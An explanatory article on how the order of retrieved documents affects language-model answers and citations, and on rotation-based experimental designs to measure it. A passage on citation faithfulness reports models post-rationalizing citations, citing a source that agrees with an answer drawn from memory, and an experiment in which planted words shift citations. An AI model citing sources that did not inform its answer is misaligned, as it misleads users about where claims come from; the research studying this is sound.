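# Position sensitivity of language models reading several documents, and how rotating the documents measures it

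## How documents reach a language model, and what their order should not change

A large language model continues a text it is given, called the prompt. Many current systems, including the search modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, search for documents, add them to the prompt along with the question, and have the model answer from them and cite its sources. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A prompt is a single sequence, so the documents must appear in some order, and the model may answer differently or cite different sources if that order changes. This is called position sensitivity. Experimenters usually measure it by rotating the documents, moving each one along by one place between calls until every document has appeared in every position once.

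*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) gives a clear example in which a traveller who seldom goes abroad asks whether to use Mobile Passport Control, a free app, or Global Entry, a membership that costs $120 for five years, when returning to the United States. GPT-5.4 ran three web searches. The first returned five pages, with the border agency's page on Mobile Passport Control at the top and its list of frequent questions about Global Entry at the bottom. The researchers swapped those two pages, kept everything else the same, including the results of the other two searches, and had the model write the final answer again. When the Global Entry page was fifth, the model cited the Mobile Passport Control page several times and never cited the Global Entry page, but when the Global Entry page was first, it cited both.

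They tried each order twice, once with the Global Entry page rewritten as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, and the result was the same. That makes only four runs, where a run is one call to the model with one fixed prompt. Models usually pick their words with some randomness. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated 120 runs without changing anything, the decision whether to cite a given page came out differently in 15 percent of them. The amount the output changes when the prompt stays the same is called the noise floor. A single case like Global Entry could fall within it, so evidence on order has to come from many questions and repeated runs.

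### From question to prompt

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of how the parts of a prompt fit together. Its prompt opens with an instruction to answer using only the search results provided, and a warning that some of them might be irrelevant. Five passages from Wikipedia follow, each with a number and a title. Document 1 concerns Asian Americans in science and technology, and Document 2 is a list of Nobel laureates in physics. The question, "who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", comes last, and the model writes its answer after it. Document 2 contains the answer, so it is the gold document. The other four are distractors, which do not contain the answer but may look as if they do.

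Some builders instead put the question before the documents. In commercial products, the documents tend to arrive through a tool call, a format that *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reproduces. A system message sets general rules, the user's question follows, the model issues a search request, and a server returns a list of titles, web addresses and full page texts. The model then answers with all of this in its context.

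A system that shows its sources also needs an instruction to cite and a label on each document for the model to cite it by. The label can be a web address, an arbitrary code or a running number. Running numbers complicate experiments because they change with position. A passage moved from first to third place gets a new number unless the experimenter keeps the old one. The wording of the instruction also matters. Selvam and Ghosh told the model to cite a source for every factual sentence, and when the model first answered their questions, the typical answer carried 29 citation markers spread over six documents. The ordinary ChatGPT answers collected for *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) cited two pages on average. A page has far fewer chances to be cited in such answers, so a result about citations under one instruction may not hold under the other.

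The order of the documents normally comes from the search engine, which sorts its results by estimated relevance. The simplest program pastes them in that order by default, so in a working system the earlier documents are also, on the whole, the better ones. Other orders are possible. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared the search order with a shuffled one and with an inverted one that puts the best-ranked passage right next to the question.

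This makes ordinary usage data hard to interpret. Chen and Koudas replayed 651 commercial questions through the model behind ChatGPT's answers and found that it consults about 26 pages per question and cites three. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages its own search ranked first and 3.5 percent of those ranked 11 to 20. The top pages may have been better, or the model may favour whatever comes first, and the logs fit both explanations.

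Only an experiment that moves a document while keeping its content fixed can separate the effect of position from that of quality, and the two groups that ran one got rather different results. In the searches that Selvam and Ghosh collected, the model cited 85.1 percent of the pages in first place and 42.8 percent of those in fifth, a gap of 42 points. When they placed the same page above or below a rival, the gap was 7.9 points, and in a further 56 pairs it was zero. These figures come from different sets of pages, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of quality. For each of 100 questions, Chen and Koudas showed the models eight sources in eight orders. The model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60 percent of answers when it came first and in 43 percent when it came last. The model behind Gemini cited it in 57 to 59 percent wherever it appeared. The search ranking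 still predicted citations after they scrambled the positions, so quality, or something else the ranking picks up, also plays a part.

### The ideal of permutation invariance

If five web pages bear on a question and have no natural sequence, the answer should be the same whatever order they appear in. Researchers call this property permutation invariance, where a permutation is one ordering of a set. The number of possible orders for *k* documents is *k*! (*k* factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), which is 120 for five documents and more than 3.6 million for ten. Because testing every order quickly becomes impractical, researchers rotate the documents instead, which requires only *k* orders.

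Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, write the ideal as a formula. Let *f* be the model and *q* the question, and let π₁ and π₂ be any two orders of the same documents. Then

*f*(*q*, π₁) ≈ *f*(*q*, π₂).

The sign means "about equal" because two answers can differ in wording and still agree. This condition applies to every question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, state a weaker condition, that the model's average score over a set of questions should be about the same in any two orders.

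The weaker version can hold while the stronger one fails badly. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 70 of a hundred correctly in one order, and questions 31 to 100 in another. It scores 70 percent both times, yet 60 of its answers have gone from right to wrong or the other way. Li and colleagues report that, with twenty English documents in the prompt, moving the gold document changed the score of GPT-5.2 by at most 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. These figures describe changes in the average score, not how many individual answers changed. Experimenters often measure the latter by the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer or citation is not the same in all the orders tried.

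A model's answer should depend on the order of the documents when that order carries information, as it does for the chapters of a novel, the steps of a procedure or the messages in an email thread. If a prompt contains an undated notice and a later, undated correction, only their order shows which one is in force, and a model that ignored it would be making a mistake. If both are dated, the order is redundant and should not affect the answer. If the instruction states that the documents run from most to least reliable, a model that gives the first one more weight is following the instruction.

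Search results are a less clear case, because a model told that the documents are "search results" might reasonably expect the best one to come first and favour documents near the top. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, the distractors were in order of decreasing relevance. To check whether this expectation explained their results, they also shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, and they found the same pattern. The models did best when the gold document was near the beginning or the end, and an expectation of ranked results could explain only the better performance near the beginning.

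### Answering, using and citing

Studies of document order measure different outcomes, and a result about one of them often gets read as a result about another.

The correctness of the answer is the easiest to check. Liu and colleagues asked questions with known answers and checked whether the output contained any accepted answer. But a correct answer does not show that the model needed the documents. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 percent of their questions correctly with no documents, using what it had learned in training, and 88.3 percent with only the gold document in the prompt.

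Here, a model uses a document if removing the document changes its answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six models on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Average accuracy was 82.4 percent without any document, 91.6 percent with a page that supported the right answer, and 42.5 percent with a page that contradicted it. The models clearly used the pages they received, even when those pages were wrong. However, the removal test can miss a document the model used if another document contains the same fact. Both border-agency pages state the $120 fee, so deleting either one would leave the fee in the answer, even if the model had taken it from the deleted page.

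Citing a document means only that the model prints its label. The usual measure is the citation rate, the share of runs in which the model cites the document at least once. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones, and later work builds on this distinction. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's night-life. A model that already knows the answer may write "Berlin" from memory and then cite the first document because it agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. This citation is correct but unfaithful, and in the answer it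 looks the same as a faithful one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether repeating part of a model's answer in another passage would change its citation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five numbered passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that was also in the prompt, and asked again. The answer stayed the same and the citation moved to the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still there. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation followed the planted words in 9 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent on questions about ordinary web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia result as roughly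 one unfaithful citation in seven. That figure measures how often a planted phrase moved the citation, and it is harder to say how often a repeated phrase does so in unaltered pages.

There is also some evidence on the mechanism. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant document, and copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones moved the model toward printing a citation marker. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name occurred in the document and in the question. The model's internal state at the answer word, where one would look for a link between forming the answer and citing a source for it, was not among the strongest influences. The study tested only one small model on single-fact questions, but it suggests how citing can happen alongside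 answering without resulting from it.

Reordering the documents can change a model's citations without changing what the model relies on. That may be all that happened with the Global Entry page, which gained one citation when it moved to the top, on a sentence about the scheme's extra benefits. Nothing in the result shows that the model drew on the page more than it did in the other order.

### Position and relative order

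Han and colleagues asked models 920 health questions, each with two pages that gave opposite answers. For a question on whether vaping is harmful, one page warned of a lung condition known as popcorn lung, and the other denied any harm. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4 and 25.2 percent of a model's answers, and every model was right more often with the correct page first (82.5 percent against 71.4 on average). These changes were not due to chance, because the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of having it generate text.

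Two effects could produce this. One is position bias, an advantage or disadvantage that a document gets from its place in the prompt, whatever it contains. Researchers call an advantage near the start primacy and one near the end recency. A model with a strong primacy bias would favour the warning in first place for the same reason that it would favour a recipe there. The other is a relative-order effect, which depends on which document comes before which. Perhaps the denial carries less weight after the warning because the model processes it in light of the warning, and this would happen wherever in the prompt the two pages stood.

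With only two pages, a warning and a denial, a study can't distinguish the effect of being at the start of the prompt from the effect of coming before the other page, because the warning is in position 1 exactly when it precedes the denial. Adding ten unrelated pages in front of both moves the warning to position 11 and the denial to position 12 but keeps their relative order. Reversing the pair should then matter much less if the effect came from being at the start of the prompt, and about as much as before if it came from relative order. Every study with two sources has this limitation, including that of Vishwakarma and colleagues, who chose two because two sources have only two orders to balance.

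The effects can be separated in larger sets. Zhang and colleagues fixed the gold document in first place among five and permuted the other four, and the answers still varied. Since the gold document never moved, the variation must come from the arrangement of the distractors, either where each one stood or which preceded which. In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) model these two possibilities separately and prove that rotation cancels a preference for certain positions but not all effects of precedence. Their work covers answer options and candidate responses that a model has to judge, and they did not test retrieved documents.

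## Measuring position sensitivity by rotating and relabelling documents

Rotation separates the effect of a document's position from that of its quality, which a single order cannot do. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, because a model that favours one answer slot scores above chance whenever the right answer is in that slot. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, points out that in a single order, such a model can't be told apart by its score from one that recognised the answer.

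### The procedure

The steps below measure citations. A study of answers follows them too, with "gave the right answer" in place of "cited the document".

1. Fix the question, the *K* documents, the instruction and a base order. From here on, only the order and the labels may change. Selvam and Ghosh enforced this with a program that compared each altered transcript with the original and refused to call the model if any other field differed.
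2. Make the *K* rotations. If the base order is B C A D, they are B C A D, D B C A, A D B C and C A D B.
3. Print a label on each document, and keep a key that records which document carried which label in each prompt.
4. Run each prompt several times, in separate calls, so that no answer can influence the next one.
5. Find the labels in each answer and use the key to translate them back into documents.
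6. For each document in each position, compute the share of runs in which the model cited it. This gives a table with *K* rows and *K* columns, and no cell is empty, because each document stands in each position in exactly one rotation.

It is easy to forget to translate the labels back to documents. If the labels are running numbers and a model cites [1] in all four rotations above, its output looks stable, but it has cited B, D, A and C in turn. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write the key as a function that takes the printed label and the order and returns the underlying item. They judge a model's consistency only by the item this function returns.

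Some answers contain no readable label, or a label that no document carries. Leaving them out can change a result considerably. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions, and in one set-up their program could match only 921 of its 1,140 answers to an option. The model's accuracy was 59.2 percent with the unmatched answers counted as wrong and 73.3 percent with them left out. Rotation is another reason to count such answers. If a model fails to give a valid label more often when a long document is last, dropping those failures gives that arrangement less weight than the others and undoes the balance that rotation is meant to provide.

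The base order determines which *K* of the *K*! possible orders the experiment covers. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way of reading a model's choice from a list of options, suggests sorting the list by its text before rotating it, so that the same items produce the same set of prompts whatever order they arrive in. The report does not test how much sorting changes the results.

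### Why rotation cancels a position's advantage

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) prove that rotation removes position bias under one assumption. They rotated the options in multiple-choice questions that tracked models' beliefs as evidence came in. With a small change, the proof also applies to citation rates.

Let *r*(*i*, *p*) be the citation rate of document *i* when it stands in position *p*. The assumption is that this rate is a sum of two parts,

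*r*(*i*, *p*) = *w*ᵢ + *b*ₚ,

where *w*ᵢ is the document's worth and *b*ₚ is the offset of the position, which is the same for whatever document stands there. The offsets sum to zero over the *K* positions.

Number the rotations *j* = 0, 1, …, *K* − 1. In rotation *j*, the document that is *i*-th in the base order stands in position ((*i* − 1 + *j*) mod *K*) + 1, where "mod *K*" means the remainder after dividing by *K*. As *j* runs through its *K* values, this expression takes each value from 1 to *K* exactly once. So the average for document *i* over the rotations is

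*w*ᵢ + (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*_K)/*K* = *w*ᵢ,

which is its worth alone. The average at a position works the same way. Each document stands in position *p* in exactly one rotation, so the average there is *w̄* + *b*ₚ, where *w̄* is the mean worth of all the documents. Subtracting the overall average citation rate, which is also *w̄*, leaves the offset.

The small change is that, for citations, the offsets sum to zero only by convention. In a multiple-choice question the probabilities of the options must add up to 1 in every order, which forces the offsets to sum to zero and makes the overall average 1/*K*. Citation rates have no such constraint, because a model can cite every document or none. If the offsets averaged 0.05, one could add 0.05 to every worth and subtract it from every offset without changing any predicted rate. "Worth" therefore means a document's citation rate averaged over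 the positions in this prompt. The differences in worth between documents don't depend on the convention.

In an invented example, four documents have worths of 0.6 (A), 0.4 (B), 0.3 (C) and 0.1 (D), and the four positions have offsets of +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. In the base order, B C A D, the model cites B in 0.4 + 0.2 = 60 percent of runs and A in 0.6 − 0.1 = 50 percent, so an experimenter who tested only this order would conclude that B is the better source. The four rotations give the following citation rates.

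| Document | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A now leads B by 0.6 to 0.4, and the row averages equal the worths. Subtracting 0.35 from each average in the bottom row recovers +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.

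The table also lets us check whether worth and offset add. If they do, each cell equals its row average plus its column average minus the overall average, which for A in position 1 is 0.60 + 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.8. If cells differ from this prediction by more than chance, the advantage of a position depends on which document is there or on the documents around it. With the *K* rotations alone, experimenters can't distinguish these two explanations, so they also use reversed or otherwise balanced orders.

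A model's average results can differ widely between positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had models grade texts by choosing one of five scores, each with a printed description. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every place, which means a model with no position bias would choose each place 20 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first place, choosing it 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. The prompts were the same, so the direction of the bias depends on the model, and an experimenter can't assume it in advance.

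Worth and position offsets cannot simply add in every case. D's rate is already zero in the last two positions, and if its worth were 0.05, the additive formula would predict a citation rate of −5 percent. The *AnyJev Technical Report* assumes that offsets add on a logarithmic scale, so that the probability of option *i* in position *j* is proportional to exp(*c*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ), where *c*ᵢ plays the role of worth. The method averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the rotations, then converts the averages back to probabilities. The *b*'s add up to the same total for every option, and the remaining terms are also the same for all options, so the result depends only on the *c*'s.

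The counterpart for a citation rate *r* is the log-odds, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The choice of scale affects the size of a document's average more than its ranking. For example, if a model would cite a document in 88 percent of runs in a neutral position, and one position adds 2 to its log-odds while another subtracts 2, the rates in those positions are 98 and 50 percent. Their plain average is 74 percent, well short of 88. But the same offsets apply to every document, so the one with the higher worth gets the higher average on either scale. A practical drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite for any cell where the model cited the document in every run or in none, and such cells are common with five runs per prompt.

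Floor and ceiling effects also limit what an experiment can detect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models that run on local machines, describes experiments by Tamba that tested every order of the answer options. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's base accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Above that range, the model was right nearly every time, wherever the answer was placed. Similarly, an experimenter can learn little about position from a document that a model always cites.

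### What the label adds

A label can carry an advantage of its own. Models may favour "[1]" or "A" as a symbol, whatever document it marks and wherever that document stands, and researchers call this label bias or token bias. Adding it to the formula gives

*r* = *w* + *b* + *l*,

where *l* is the offset of the label. What rotation then measures depends on how the experimenter hands out the labels.

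The most common rule is to number the documents from the top, so that each label stays with its position. As the documents rotate, each one gets every number once, so the comparison between documents is fair. However, the position averages measure only the sum *b* + *l*. If the document at the top does well, we can't tell whether the model favours the top position or the number 1.

Another rule lets each document keep its label as it moves. The label's effect then drops out of the position averages and is added to the document's worth, so each row average is *w* + *l*. Suppose that in the invented example the offsets belonged to the labels [1] to [4], the places had no effect, and B, C, A and D kept those labels through every rotation. The model would cite B in 60 percent of runs and A in 50 percent in all four orders. Rotation would return the same wrong winner as the single order, and the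 flat position averages would give no sign of the error.

The remaining option is to label documents with arbitrary codes that have no natural sequence, such as strings of random characters. If the experimenter draws new codes for each run, any preference for particular codes spreads evenly over documents and positions and adds only noise. Selvam and Ghosh used codes with no natural sequence so that the model saw the pages in order without a number or rank attached, but they set the codes by a fixed rule instead of drawing them at random. If a page keeps its code in both orders, subtracting its citation rate in one order from its rate in the other cancels any preference for the code.

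Labelling documents with arbitrary codes suits a study of causes. Numbering them in order may be better for measuring the effect of the top place in a product with numbered sources, because each place in that product always has the same number.

To measure the effects of place and label separately, one has to permute them separately. With four documents, combining the four rotations of the documents with the four rotations of the labels gives 16 prompts, in which each document appears in every place with every label. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, did something similar on a larger scale. Their models had to pick a suitable person for a job from 15 résumés, labelled A to O. The résumés averaged 1,214 tokens (the word pieces that models process), so the task is more like answering from web pages than a multiple-choice test is.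 Fifteen résumés and fifteen letters can each be ordered in 15! ways, so Du and Liu used two designs that needed fewer prompts.

To measure the effect of position, they put the matching résumé in each position in turn, kept the other fourteen in the same relative order, and shuffled the letters at random for each job so that, over many jobs, no letter stayed tied to one position. To measure the effect of a letter, they gave the matching résumé the letter under test and labelled the others with lowercase letters from a fixed reference set. If the other labels came from the same alphabet as the letter under test, switching the first label from "A" to "C" would also change the third label, and the comparison would no longer isolate one letter.

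One of their models was ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model that they had trained further on lists of résumés. With the letters in alphabetical order, it did well when the matching résumé came first. Shuffling the letters weakened its preference for the first position, and Du and Liu attribute most of the earlier advantage to the letter "A". The model still had a position bias, but its pattern across positions had changed. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model always ranks the right résumé first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second, still differed by 0.21 between the best and worst positions.

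The same model ranked the matching résumé best when "A" stood in position 1, "D" in position 4 and "G" in position 7, matching their places in the alphabet. This doesn't fit the formula with its three separate terms, because the effect of a letter depended on its position. A similar problem could arise in experiments where numbered documents keep their numbers when the documents are rotated. Lists in a model's training data nearly always begin with [1], so starting a list with [3] could itself change what the model cites.

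The relative effects of position and labels differ in other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested the idea that such biases come from the label symbols, in which case the preference should move when the symbols change. On its legal questions, the bias depended mostly on position and less on the symbols. Zheng and colleagues likewise tested changing the labels alone, the order alone, and both together. There is no general rule about which matters more, so a study that attributes a bias to position has to separate the two effects for its own model and kind of document.

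### Flip rate and spread by position

The table of citation rates covers one question. To summarize results across many questions, experimenters usually report two numbers, the flip rate and the spread by position. Hanna and Feng compute the flip rate over all the rotations, after translating each choice back to the content of the option. The spread by position is the standard deviation of the model's accuracies when the right option stands first, second, and so on. With retrieved documents, the accuracies are grouped by the position of the gold document. For citations, one can use the average citation rate at each position. In the invented example these averages are 0.55, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.25, and their standard deviation is 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

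They compute the spread from all the rotations together, so that every question contributes once to every position. A spread from a single order compares different questions at each position, so it can appear even when position has no effect. One of their methods shows the model one option at a time, so that no option has a position, and it still produced a spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. This is partly because options like "all of the above" usually come last in a printed test, and a model that sees one option at a time can't judge them. Of the 41 questions with a right answer of this type, 37 had it in position D. Without those questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4 to 82.6 percent. Search results have a similar problem, because the questions whose gold document the search engine ranked first may be easier.

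The table below covers 1,140 MMLU questions. "Reasoning" means that the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering. For 100 of the questions, Hanna and Feng sent the identical prompt four times, and the last column gives the share of these for which the model's choice changed at least once.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate over rotations (%) | Spread by position (points) | Changed in identical runs (%) |
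|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning | 89.1 | 13.1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 86.8 | 21.3 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 75.3 | 33.8 | 3.6 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 65.6 | 53.3 | 0.8 | 27 |

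Accuracy, flip rate and spread do not rise and fall together. When Llama reasoned before answering, its spread fell from 5.6 points to 0.8 and its accuracy rose, but it still changed its answer on more than half of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no spread but changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered without seeing the options and then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate fell from 20.3 to 12.6 percent and its accuracy did not change. When a text-matching program did the matching instead, the flip rate was zero because the answer never depended on the order, but accuracy fell to 46.7 percent.

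Flip rate and spread differ because answers that change from right to wrong can cancel those that change from wrong to right in the spread, but not in the flip rate. The spread therefore responds to position bias, which pushes all questions the same way, while the flip rate responds to any position sensitivity. *Bits or permutations?* reports a similar division across 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. The flip rate was associated with accuracy and the uncertainty of the model's output, and the imbalance between letters was associated with the model's preference for particular letters.

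The flip rate is also coarse, since it treats a question the same way whether one of the *K* orders changes the answer or every order gives a different one. Zheng and colleagues use a finer measure for four-option questions. They run all 24 orders and record the share that agree with the most frequent choice, so a model that deviates once scores 23/24.

### Separating order from chance

A model that ignores order altogether can still have a high flip rate. Suppose it cites a certain document with probability *p* in every run, wherever the document stands. With one run in each of *K* rotations, the chance that the results are not all the same is

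1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

For *p* = 0.9 this is 34 percent with four rotations and 65 percent with ten. Flips between rotations are evidence of position sensitivity only if there are more of them than flips between identical prompts. The comparison must use as many identical runs as rotations, because both kinds of flips increase with the number of runs.

The last two columns of flips in the table above allow this comparison, since a four-option question has four rotations and Hanna and Feng also sent the identical prompt four times. GPT-4.1 mini without reasoning has a flip rate of 20 percent under rotation and zero under repetition, which leaves little doubt that rotation affects its answers. For Qwen with reasoning the rates are 34 and 21 percent, so a good part of the apparent sensitivity could be chance, and a count of 21 in 100 is itself uncertain by about eight points either way. These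 models ran at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token and should in principle give the same answer every time. Models reached over the internet do not always do so, and Hanna and Feng warn that some of their flips may come from this. Long answers with citations, at ordinary settings, leave more room for chance, as the 15 percent of changed decisions in Selvam and Ghosh's repeated runs suggests.

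Repeated runs also make it possible to separate variance due to chance from variance due to order. In the invented example, document A has citation rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 across the four positions. If a run counts as 1 when the model cites A and 0 when it does not, the variance between identical runs is *r*(1 − *r*) at a citation rate of *r*. The average of this over the four positions is 0.225, which is the variance due to chance. The variance due to order is 0.015, the variance of the four rates around their mean of 0.6. The total variance of a run in a randomly chosen position is the sum of the two, 0.24. Order accounts for about 6 percent of it, even though moving A from last place to first raises its citation rate from 50 to 80 percent.

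An experimenter doesn't know the true rates and has to estimate them from *R* runs per rotation. The variance of the estimated rates then contains the effect of order plus the chance variance divided by *R*, so

variance due to order ≈ variance of the estimated rates − (variance between identical runs)/*R*.

With five runs per rotation, the term to subtract is 0.045 in this example, three times the effect being measured. The two are equal at 15 runs per rotation. With a single run per rotation, the split is impossible because there are no repeated runs from which to estimate the chance variance.

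Xu and colleagues tested whether any improvement from averaging over ten orders comes from cancelling position bias or merely from ten answers being steadier than one. They compared three methods, each using ten calls per graded text: the five rotations of the scores and their five reversals (the balanced orders), ten random orders, and one fixed order repeated ten times. They measured the correlation between the average grade and human ratings. The balanced orders did detectably better than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mainly for models with strong position bias, and never detectably worse. The gain must therefore come from varying the order, not from the extra calls.

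The balanced and random orders showed no detectable difference in 10 of the 12 combinations. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85 percent. These results are encouraging for anyone who only wants a steadier answer, but they are less informative about measuring position bias, where exact balance ensures that every document appears in every position.

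### The question as the unit of analysis

An experiment with 100 questions, four rotations and five runs of each prompt produces 2,000 answers. The 20 answers to each question share the same documents and tend to agree. If the correlation between two answers to the same question is 0.3, the average of all 2,000 is about as precise as the average of 300 independent answers (2,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.3). A confidence interval that treats the 2,000 answers as independent is far too narrow.

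The remedy is to reduce each question to one number, such as the gold document's citation rate in first place minus its rate in last place, and study how that number varies across questions. The subtraction removes the effect of the document's general quality. The bootstrap is a common way to get the confidence interval. Hanna and Feng draw 10,000 new sets of questions from the original set, with some questions repeated and others absent, keep all the rotations of a question together, and recompute the measure each time. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

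Sometimes even the question is too small a unit to resample. Selvam and Ghosh had 113 pairs of pages, but they had written some of the queries about the same fact. So they grouped the pairs into 89 families by fact, averaged within each family, and resampled the families.

This has a consequence for how to spend a budget. If the position effect varies between questions with variance *V*, and chance adds a variance *N* to the effect measured from a single run of each prompt, then the average over *n* questions with *R* runs each has a variance of

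*V*/*n* + *N*/(*nR*).

The total number of calls is proportional to *nR*. If that total is fixed, the second term stays the same however the calls are divided, while the first shrinks as the number of questions grows. Adding a new question therefore improves the estimate of the average position effect more than running an old one again. The extra runs are for estimating the noise floor, and they can be limited to a subset of the questions, as Hanna and Feng did.

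### Cost

Each question takes *K* × *R* calls. With five runs of each prompt, five documents take 25 calls, compared with 600 for all 120 orders. Ten documents take 50 calls, compared with more than 18 million for all orders. The amount of text the model reads grows with the square of *K*, because each prompt contains all *K* documents. Going from five documents to ten doubles both the number of prompts and the length of each, so the model reads about four times as much text.

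Rotating the labels separately from the documents multiplies the number of calls by *K* again. Drawing the labels at random for each run, as Du and Liu did for each job, adds some noise but no calls. An experimenter can also run only a few of the rotations for each question, choosing different ones for different questions. The cancellation then holds only on average over the questions, so this design can estimate a model's position bias but can't show which of four particular documents the model would favour in a fair comparison.

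## What rotation misses: mathematical analysis and exhaustive tests

Rotation puts every document in every position. The proof that this cancels position bias assumes that the outcome depends only on the document and its position. The outcome may also depend on which document comes before which, and rotation does not balance that.

### How often one document precedes another

Five documents in the base order A B C D E have these rotations:

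Rotating five documents, labeled A to E, gives the orders A B C D E, E A B C D, D E A B C, C D E A B, and B C D E A.

Of the five rotations of A B C D E, A comes before B in four and after B only in the last, B C D E A. A comes before C in three, before D in two and before E in one. In general, a document precedes the one *d* places after it in the base order in *K* − *d* of the *K* rotations. This is because each rotation is equivalent to arranging the documents in a circle, cutting it at a different gap and reading round from there. Two documents swap their order only if the cut falls in one of the *d* gaps between them.

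Suppose that page A gives the fee for a permit as $100, page B gives it as $120, and the other three pages don't mention it. Suppose also that a model always uses the fee from whichever of the two pages comes later. It has no preference for either page, but over the five rotations of A B C D E it answers $120 four times and $100 once, so B looks more persuasive. If the experimenter had started from B A C D E, A would have looked more persuasive by the same margin. Running the five prompts again would not help, because the model would give the same answers.

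The size of the error depends on the base order. The model answers $120 in 4, 3, 2 or 1 of the five rotations when B is 1, 2, 3 or 4 places after A, respectively, continuing the count from the last document to the first. These four cases are equally likely over random base orders, so the share of $120 answers has a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a single random order. Five orders drawn independently at random would also give a variance of 0.05, so for this kind of conflict, rotating the documents is no better than shuffling them five times.

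Adding the reversed orders solves the problem. Reading each rotation backwards gives

Rotating five documents that start in the order A B C D E never produces the orders E D C B A, D C B A E, C B A E D, B A E D C or A E D C B.

A precedes B in only one of these, so A and B each come first in five of the ten orders. The same holds for every pair, because whichever document comes first in *K* − *d* rotations comes second in their reversals. The invented model now answers $100 and $120 equally often, whatever the base order.

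With five documents, the minimum is ten orders if each document is to appear in each position equally often and each member of every pair is to come first equally often. The first condition requires a multiple of five orders, and the second requires an even number. With an even number *K* of documents, *K* orders can be enough, but they have to be different orders from the rotations.

### Precedence cycles

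In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan work out which order effects rotation removes and which it leaves. The main type it leaves, which they call a precedence cycle, is one in which document A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. In the table below, each of these orderings adds 1 to some outcome, such as the model's leaning towards "yes", and the opposite ordering subtracts 1.

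| Order | A and B | B and C | C and A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C A B | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| B C A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| C B A | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A C B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B A C | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The first three rows are the rotations of A B C. All three give +1, so an experimenter who rotated A B C would find a flip rate of zero and conclude that order has no effect. The three reversed orders all give −1, so the average over all six orders is zero.

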